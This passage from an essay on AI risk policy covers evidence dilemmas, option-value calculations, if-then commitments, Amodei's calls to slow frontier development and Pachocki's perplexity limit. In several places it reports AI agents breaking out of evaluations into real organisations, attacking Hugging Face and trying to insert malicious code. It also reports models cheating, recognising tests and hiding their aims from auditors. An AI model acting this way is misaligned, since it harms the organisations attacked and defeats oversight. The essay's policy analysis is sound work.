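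Employees of AI companies added their own warning in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It counts as an expert warning because its signatories help build the systems. They can describe risks that outsiders can't see, but their letter doesn't bind their employers. Some of its influence probably depends on the public, since people who distrust company leaders may be more willing to believe the staff.

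### Has anyone compared research with concern?

Imagine a donor who could spend £10 million either on studying models or on a campaign to raise public concern. A fair comparison would estimate how much each option reduced the expected harm:

ΔH = (p₁ − q₁)h₁ + (p₂ − q₂)h₂ + …

Here h₁ is the harm from one kind of accident, p₁ is its probability without the spending and q₁ is its probability with it. The sum has to include every important risk, even those that the spending makes worse. For example, research may help companies build more capable models sooner, and a campaign may produce a rule that moves the work to a less careful developer. The comparison would also need to cover many years, because a discovery can take a decade to become useful, while public attention may fade in months.

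No published study seems to have compared the effects of public concern and research on AI risk. The worst AI accidents haven't happened, so nobody can observe how their probabilities change. Even for steamboats, whose explosions could be counted, Langlois and colleagues had no measure of research to compare with the effect of the law.

Pew's figures allow only a crude check of whether public concern leads to government action. Between the summer of 2023 and June 2026, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%. In that time, governments founded AI institutes, a governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another, and the Senate preserved the states' powers to regulate AI. The level of concern can't explain the timing of these actions. But Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel or what they do about it, which may be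 what politicians respond to.

Researchers could run a better test on a smaller question by randomly assigning state legislators to receive a summary of new safety research, letters from worried constituents, both or neither, and then comparing how the four groups voted. This would measure influence on votes rather than any reduction in risk, but it would show whether each kind of message works better alone or with the other.

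There is good reason to expect that they work better together. Suppose researchers detect a share r of dangerous faults before release, and companies or governments act on a share a of what the researchers detect. The share of dangerous faults that leads to action is then

r × a

If r is 0.6 and a is 0.2, their product is 12%. Raising detection by ten percentage points would increase it to 14%, while raising action by ten points would increase it to 18%. If detection were 0.2 and action 0.6, the gains would be reversed. Extra effort helps more when it goes to whichever is lower, so research could be more useful for one risk and public pressure for another.

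Evaluators already have strong evidence that frontier models are dangerous in cyberattacks, and getting people to act on that evidence may be harder than gathering it. They are much less able to detect when a model hides its aims. Pressure on a company to fix such a fault would achieve little if nobody could find it, although pressure to restrict the model could still reduce the risk.

The formula leaves out cases in which scientific understanding or public concern works without the other. Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting because its research suggested it would help, although most of the public had never heard of the problem. Governments can also ban something before researchers understand it. But most important AI cases so far have involved both. The 2026 break-ins began in tests. Companies' disclosures gave the public something specific to worry about, and politicians then had a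 reason to investigate.

Research and concern compete for some resources, including donations and the time of people who could work on either. Concern can also discourage honesty, because a company that tests its model thoroughly and publishes an alarming result may get worse headlines than a rival that never ran the test. Both companies then have a reason to test less thoroughly next time. Laws that require every developer to report serious incidents reduce that disadvantage, because the rival has to report its own too.

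## Should rules wait for evidence?

A legislature that orders companies to report AI accidents has to write the rule before it knows what the accidents will be. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that achieve nothing or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

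The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out. Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a threshold based on training doesn't measure.

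Waiting is risky partly because some faults appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks. Evidence also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, using research from before December 2025. By July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

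Their report recommends no policy. Its writing group includes Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who have each helped propose a different solution to the dilemma.

### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued that governments should base AI policy on scientific understanding, and that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before a government adopts "highly committal policy". By July 2025 the group had grown to twenty and had made clear that it didn't want governments to wait passively. It asked them to encourage testing before release, collect reports of harm after it, and require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices. It also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, who can break a company's terms of service just by trying to jailbreak its model.

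The group is most interested in marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial with beginners measured this, because the participants without AI could still use the internet. Restricting a model for something a search engine does equally well would have major drawbacks and protect hardly anyone.

Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article. They agree that policy needs evidence, but think that requiring a high standard of proof for every rule would lead governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. The existing evidence is also a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can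 measure, such as whether a model insults a group of people, and may miss the subtler associations it makes about that group. A good record can also give false comfort, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had launched successfully nine times before the disaster of 1986.

The industry also produces much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The group did disclose such ties in 2025. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to read an argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

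Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, mostly by requiring them to check things and document them. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But poor understanding is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which can supply the missing knowledge.

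Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of this sort. Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of frontier models. Developers would have to document how they test, secure and monitor their models, and how they would shut one down. They would also have to let outsiders assess the risks and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only the goal of a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted the goal of comparing developers' records in court.

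A duty to keep records matters because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid keeping them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit. When a company follows this advice, both it and everyone else know less about its product.

By 2025 the two groups agreed on most of what governments should do first. Both wanted developers and outsiders to test models before release, and both wanted more public disclosure, incident reporting and room for independent research. They also agreed that a severe restriction needs stronger evidence than a reporting rule. They still differ mainly on how much governments should require of developers. Bommasani's group would give developers incentives to test before release, while Casper and colleagues would have the law require risk assessments.

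Both groups pay too little attention to the danger of the tests themselves. Several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during evaluations, including some that AISI ran. A law that requires tests of dangerous abilities without requiring a secure place to run them could therefore cause accidents. Casper and colleagues say that the main drawback of making developers register their models is that some would do unnecessary paperwork, which is fair for registration but would not be for these tests.

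### What waiting is worth

Process rules can start now, but someone still has to decide whether to release a particular model before anyone is sure that it is safe. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody knows how valuable it will be if left alone. An owner who waits can still build later, but one who builds can't restore the wilderness after learning how valuable it was. Waiting therefore has an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

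An invented example shows how large this value can be. Suppose that an AI system would earn £10 million a year for two years, but that there is a 5% chance that it has a fault which would cause an irreversible loss of £400 million. In millions, releasing it now is worth

2 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = 0

If the developer waits a year, learns nothing and then releases the system, it gives up half the earnings and takes the same risk. That is worth −10, so it would do better never to release the system at all. Suppose instead that a year of research produces a perfect test. The developer loses the first year's earnings, but can then release the system only if it is sound:

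0.95 × 10 = 9.5

All of this is quasi-option value, because it comes from being able to act on what the test shows.

Real tests make mistakes. Take the audit from the earlier example, which catches 60% of faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. There is an 85.5% chance that the system is sound and passes, and a 2% chance that it is faulty and passes. Waiting for this test is worth

(0.855 + 0.02) × 10 − 0.02 × 400 = 0.75

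If the test catches only 50% of faulty systems, the chance of a fault that passes rises to 2.5%, and releasing the system after a pass is worth

(0.855 + 0.025) × 10 − 0.025 × 400 = −1.2

The developer should then keep the system back even if it passes. Since no result could justify a release, the test is worth nothing.

Asking everyone to wait for evidence therefore makes sense only if the evidence is likely to be good enough to change the decision. Better research can make it good enough. If the test caught 80% of faulty systems, waiting for it would be worth 4.65. Eliminating the false alarms while the catch rate stayed at 60% would raise the value only to 1.7.

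Now suppose that the fault would cause a loss of only £40 million in the first year, and that the developer would notice and withdraw the system before it did more damage. Releasing it now is worth

10 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 17.5

That is much better than waiting for a perfect test, which is still worth 9.5, because the developer earns money in the first year while learning from the system's use whether it is safe. But being able to withdraw a system helps only if the damage done before withdrawal is bearable. If the first year's loss were still £400 million, releasing the system would be worth −0.5, however quickly the developer withdrew it afterwards.

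These sums include everyone's losses, but a company may ignore losses it doesn't have to pay for. If it would have to pay only a tenth of the original £400 million, releasing the system immediately is worth £18 million to the company and nothing to society. The company would release it immediately, even though society would gain from waiting for the perfect test. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue more generally that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. So even people who think evidence should come first have a reason to want someone other than the developer to decide when there is enough of it.

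### When the prospect of learning justifies more caution

The harm in the example happens all at once or not at all, but many harms build up gradually, and for those, economic theory supports caution less than Arrow and Fisher's result suggests. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) imagine a free product that may turn out to be toxic. People can use it in two periods. The damage comes in the second period and depends on their total use, minus any first-period use that has worn off. Scientists learn more about the product's toxicity before the second period. Should people use less of it in the first period because they expect to know more later?

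The prospect of learning more about a product's risks can be a reason either to wait or to cut back now. People can adjust once they know the facts, so cutting back now may prove an unnecessary sacrifice. Gollier and colleagues call this "learn then act". But people who expect to adjust also plan to use a lot of the product if the news is good, which makes their future riskier as seen from today. A careful person prepares for a riskier future by using less now, which is "act then learn".

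The balance depends on two features of people's preferences. Risk aversion is how much someone dislikes a gamble. Prudence is how strongly someone responds to a less certain future income by saving more. If v(x) is the benefit someone gets from having x to spend, economists measure risk aversion, A, and prudence, P, as

A = −v″ / v′ and P = −v‴ / v″

where each dash stands for one more derivative of v. Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

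P > 2A

For one common family of preferences, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Here γ measures how much someone dislikes risking a given share of their wealth. A person with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved their wealth. Someone with a lower γ would take the bet, and someone with a higher γ would refuse.

This result is surprising because it means the prospect of learning makes bold people more careful now and timid people less so. Timid people already plan to use little of a product that might be toxic. Good news would let them use more later, and because they expect to gain from that, they have less need to hold back today. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". They also find basically the same result whether or not people can reverse their earlier use. In a later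 chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to keep options open under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh it.

Precaution may still be right, because the condition concerns only the additional caution that comes from expecting to learn more. If a product is dangerous enough, people should use less of it even if no one ever studies it again.

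Some decisions about AI are harder to reverse than others. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. Reliance on AI tools is easier to reverse. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that it can weaken people's critical thinking, but a person who notices this can cut back. Uncertainty about harm is therefore a much better reason for caution about publishing weights than about letting students use a chatbot.

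### If nobody knows the probability

Whether to release the invented system or wait depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance of a fault. If the chance were 1%, releasing the system immediately would be worth 16, and waiting even for a perfect test would be worth only 9.9. The two options are equally good at a probability of about 2.6%. Waiting for the test that catches 60% of faults is the best choice only if the probability is between about 4.7% and 5.5%. Below that range, the developer should release the system at once, and above it, the developer shouldn't release it even if it passes the test.

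Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, who also belongs to Bommasani's group, think such calculations are no use for AI catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has a similar record or a precise model for AI catastrophes, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. They also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

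Nobody should trust a precise total, but even if nobody names a probability, someone still has to decide whether to release the system. Anyone who releases it instead of waiting for the perfect test is acting as if the chance of a fault were below 2.6%. The calculation also shows which facts matter most, such as whether the damage is reversible and how many faults the test misses. People can investigate those facts without agreeing on the chance of catastrophe.

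Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, controls on dangerous materials and laboratory equipment make it harder to build a biological weapon, with or without help from AI. They also support research on risks, transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, because these are useful however AI turns out. They reject most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for building it or bans on publishing weights. Cheaper training makes such limits harder to enforce, and if everyone depends on a few companies' models, a flaw in one of them affects a huge number of people.

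The break-ins of 2026 give this view mixed support. When an agent that AISI was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project, the project's volunteer maintainer refused it. AISI's containment had failed, but a later defence worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But they also write that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents that broke into real organisations were still being tested, and nobody had trusted them with access to those organisations.

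Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models is harder to defend. They acknowledge that releasing more open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, publication is the irreversible step, and a temporary limit on it keeps both options open. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even a temporary limit could have lasting effects, because it could help a few companies dominate the market, and they may be very hard to dislodge.

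### Deciding before the result is known

People who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

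The rule applies if a model's advice would give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. This person is assumed to have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop even a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models approached this threshold.

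Karnofsky presents this as a compromise. People who expect the dangerous ability soon get protection soon, while people who think it will never arrive agree to little more than paying for some tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise notes that such commitments needn't slow development unless the conditions are met, apart from the work of designing and running the tests.

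If-then commitments also fix a weakness in open-ended calls for more research. The test that caught half the faults was useless because no result would have changed the decision. Someone who signs an if-then commitment has to say in advance which result would change their decision. If a company gets that result and asks for one more study, it is visibly breaking a promise. Philip Morris promised in 1954 to stop business if it knew its product was harmful, but that promise was much weaker because it left the company to judge when it knew.

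It is hard to find out whether a model has crossed the line. Nobody can give beginners a model and ask them to build a real weapon, so evaluators mostly use much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks probably can't help with the real one, but evaluators learn very little when a model passes. When companies added safeguards to their new models as a precaution in 2025, the models had passed the easier tasks, but the companies didn't know whether they could help a beginner build a weapon.

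Those companies acted without proof of danger because they lacked proof of safety. An if-then commitment can therefore be research-led or precautionary, depending on how its condition is worded. "If tests show that the model can do this" puts the burden of proof on those who are worried, while "unless tests show that it can't" puts it on the developer. Karnofsky suggests a position between the two, acting when tests indicate that a model is getting close to having the capability.

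Companies also differ in what they promise to do. In the versions of their policies that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would stop developing a model at the highest level of risk, while NVIDIA would complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from a committee, which could be its own ethics committee. Few of these policies set the kind of numerical limits on risk that nuclear regulators set. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

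The case of GPT-6 Astra showed that such a commitment can be useful but leaves a lot to the company. OpenAI responded within a day to signs that the model had reached the Critical level, but it had written the threshold itself and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thinks that in the long run such promises need to be backed by regulation and probably international agreements. For now, he suggests that a company could include an escape clause letting it drop its commitments if a competitor without any was close to building a more capable model. Some companies may not sign without such a clause, but it would release them from the promise when competition makes it most valuable.

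People can also change their minds about what the "if" should have been. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that a commitment written in 2020 might have been triggered by an AI that appeared deceptive or misaligned, or that pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things or come close, so the essay argues that companies should pause, as if they had made that commitment. A company could answer that researchers have learned a lot since 2020, and that deception in a contrived test now looks less alarming than it would have then. That may well be true, but a developer can say the same about any condition its model has just met. A commitment is therefore much stronger if someone other than the developer has to agree before its conditions change.

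## Should development slow until understanding catches up?

An if-then commitment holds back one model when a test goes badly. In 2026 some of the people most committed to studying AI began to call for slower progress on all frontier models so that research could keep up. Amodei is the clearest example, because his 2025 case for interpretability opened with the claim that nobody could stop AI's progress.

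### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thought the six-month pause thousands of people requested in 2023 made little sense because he couldn't see what anyone would have done with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems would, he writes, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now have those abilities and sometimes misuse them, so researchers have something to study.

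Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. First, he writes, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it does more of the work of building its next generation. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it would be "full" if no people took part. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment.

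Dario Amodei would use the time gained by slowing down for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then setting common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. But Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* (2026) pointed out that his essay set no timetable, no limit on computing power and no common measure of how much each company should slow down.

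On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines principles for a law and describes what Anthropic has already done. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

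Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A new model that helps with research speeds up the development of the next one, which then does the same for the one after it. Waiting in each round slows the cycle and gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successor. He also wants the law to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

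He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### Do researchers need newer models to study?

Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause can also be used against slowing down now. If the most dangerous faults appear only in more capable models, researchers who spend two years on the models of 2026 may be studying the wrong systems.

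But current models already cheat, recognise tests and attack real systems, and researchers can't yet explain most of this. Researchers are also still learning from older models. Cammarata drew new conclusions in 2026 from a neuron in an image model built in 2014, and emergent misalignment was discovered in GPT-4o the year after OpenAI released it. Researchers would therefore probably have learned more from a pause in 2023 than Amodei allows, although they could not have learned how hundreds of agents behave together. The need for newer models is a good argument against an indefinite halt, but a much weaker one against a delay of some months, because researchers already have more faults to investigate than they can handle.

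### Reasons to doubt the commitment

In February 2026, less than seven months before its chief executive told the industry to slow down, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change was part of a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

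This change is evidence against relying on Anthropic's voluntary promises, including a 14-day wait that it calls an experiment. But it doesn't refute the argument for slowing down. If competition can make a company drop a promise to pause, that is a reason to put the promise into law, as Amodei now wants. The six-week delay counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company announced it without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

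Others suspect a commercial motive, though a company can profit from a policy that is also right. In June, Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, remarked that a pause would be convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The price may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently didn't regard the six-week delay as a heavy loss.

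Some academics doubt that there is a runaway process to slow down. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The best public evidence against this view is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. It shows that progress has sped up, but not that it will keep speeding up.

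### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of brake on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until people can understand and monitor AI better. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. The model reads the text and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is

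L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token, p₂ to the second and so on, and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power L. Suppose that three tokens had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Then L is 1.07 and the perplexity is 2.9, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have an L of zero.

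Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code, and competitors could use those scores to judge how far the company has progressed. For the middle column below, we assume that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive written reasoning |
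| 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | about 2.0 | Unknown |

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more surprises in the last range, along with models that recognise tests more often and are harder to audit. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. He thinks research on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

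Perplexity has one practical advantage over a test of dangerous abilities, which is that developers could predict when a model would reach a limit and stop training before it did. They can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, and existing theory predicts such averages fairly well. Evaluators usually discover a dangerous ability only once the model exists.

However, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes a model far more useful without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but doesn't say which.

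Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. No model can reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. A model that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only a sixth if it is 0.2. A limit of 0.7 could therefore be close to the best score pretraining can achieve or far from it.

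These problems matter less than the agreement's lack of a defined milestone that would allow developers to go further. Pachocki's one example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters reporting cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki also set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

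Still, under Pachocki's plan a company would have to stay at the limit until people had learned something specific. A fixed wait lets the company use its new model for research after 90 days, even if nobody has learned anything about it.

### Is a short delay too short?

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think interpretability is far too undeveloped for this. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they guess that the field would have to be 50 to 5,000 times as advanced as it is now to solve the big problems in AI. They doubt it can catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models tends to be much more complex than the last. Even if the field became twice as advanced every year, it would need nearly six years to close the smaller gap and about twelve to close the larger one.

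The proposed waits would delay development by much less than that. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how quickly AI would improve as it automated its own research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei's "extra year or two" is about three to six times as long as the 126-day delay.

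These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and they cover only the waiting period. The rule that would block a model until safety improves could cause a much longer delay, or none, depending on where Congress set the thresholds.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. Some politicians agree that slowing down isn't enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

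A supporter of short delays can answer that research can help before it is finished. The invented audit caught 60% of faulty models and left a 2.3% chance of a fault after a clean result. If a few months of work raised the catch rate to 80%, that chance would fall to about 1.2%. Halving the risk is valuable when the worst likely outcome is another break-in, but it does little to reassure people who expect one missed fault in a much more capable system to kill everyone. They disagree with Amodei mostly about how bad the first serious failure would be, which better audits won't resolve.

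### Rivals and incumbents

Not all of Anthropic's competitors have slowed down with it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his company, although Altman has said he agrees that the industry needs to pace itself.

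A law could bind every American developer, but not Chinese ones. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 126 days from a 60-day wait would fit within that lead. A slowdown of a year or two would use it up unless China also slowed down or the lead grew. Amodei hopes to increase the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing the theft and unauthorised copying of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has room for reasonable precautions. But according to Diario TI, Amodei concedes that a worldwide pause would be hard to verify and is unlikely soon.

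The objection about rivals is weak against the short delays that Amodei has actually proposed, but much stronger against the long one that he says would greatly reduce the risk.

Slower development could also protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that such rules would let incumbents write the terms and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold this power. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse on X worries about a shortage of inspectors. If only three firms were qualified to assess models and each appointment took nine months, a new company could run out of money before anyone examined its model.

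The same newsletter describes a bill that partly answers this concern. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require continuous assessment by a licensed organisation only for companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Anthropic's waiting period likewise covers only models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would slow the leaders but not companies that are catching up. The concern is more serious for private agreements, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

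### What would the time buy?

Some research takes months however much a company spends on it. The laboratory trial with beginners needed eight weeks of sessions, and its results came out six months later. METR's review of Anthropic's research took about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. A wait of 14 or 60 days would be too short for a review like METR's. A 90-day wait would be long enough for the review, but not for a trial like the one with beginners. Training new interpretability researchers also takes time, and some faults appear only after many people have used a model for a while. A wait before a company uses a model internally would not show how the public will use it.

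Other research mainly needs people and computing power. Automated researchers found their best repairs within 48 hours, and a developer with more chips could work on more faults at once. Measuring an audit's catch rate properly would take hundreds of planted faults, but different teams could plant and search for them at the same time. AI tools could also describe many neurons at once. A company could do all this without delaying anything by moving staff and chips from capability work.

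In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz recalls that until the attack on Hugging Face he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because it was premature and the available tools were poor, but that he wanted them to put much more into alignment and safety. Part of the case for delay is a case for spending more on that work. Anthropic is combining the two by using its six-week delay to move technical staff into security and alignment. A delay without such a move could achieve very little, because the same people would go on making models more capable with the tools they already had.

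Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much risk a month of delay would remove. Gould and Bostock calculate how much time a wait would gain, but not what researchers would learn in that time. Amodei says that a year or two could "greatly" reduce the risk, but gives no figure. To make an estimate, researchers would need to know how quickly audits, monitors and repairs improve, and how much of that improvement would still apply to the next model. Companies could start collecting data on the rate of improvement by giving auditors the same planted faults every few months and publishing how many the auditors find.

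The same test could help decide when a delay should end. Developers might agree, for example, to stay below a limit until outside auditors could find 90% of planted faults in models trained to hide them, or until a monitor could catch most staged attacks without reading a chain of thought. Either standard might prove too easy or impossible to meet, and no developer has agreed to one. But without some standard, a delay can end because people have run out of patience. BOAC's first grounding of the Comet ended before anyone knew the cause of the crash. Anthropic's delay runs until January, and Amodei has said it will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress.
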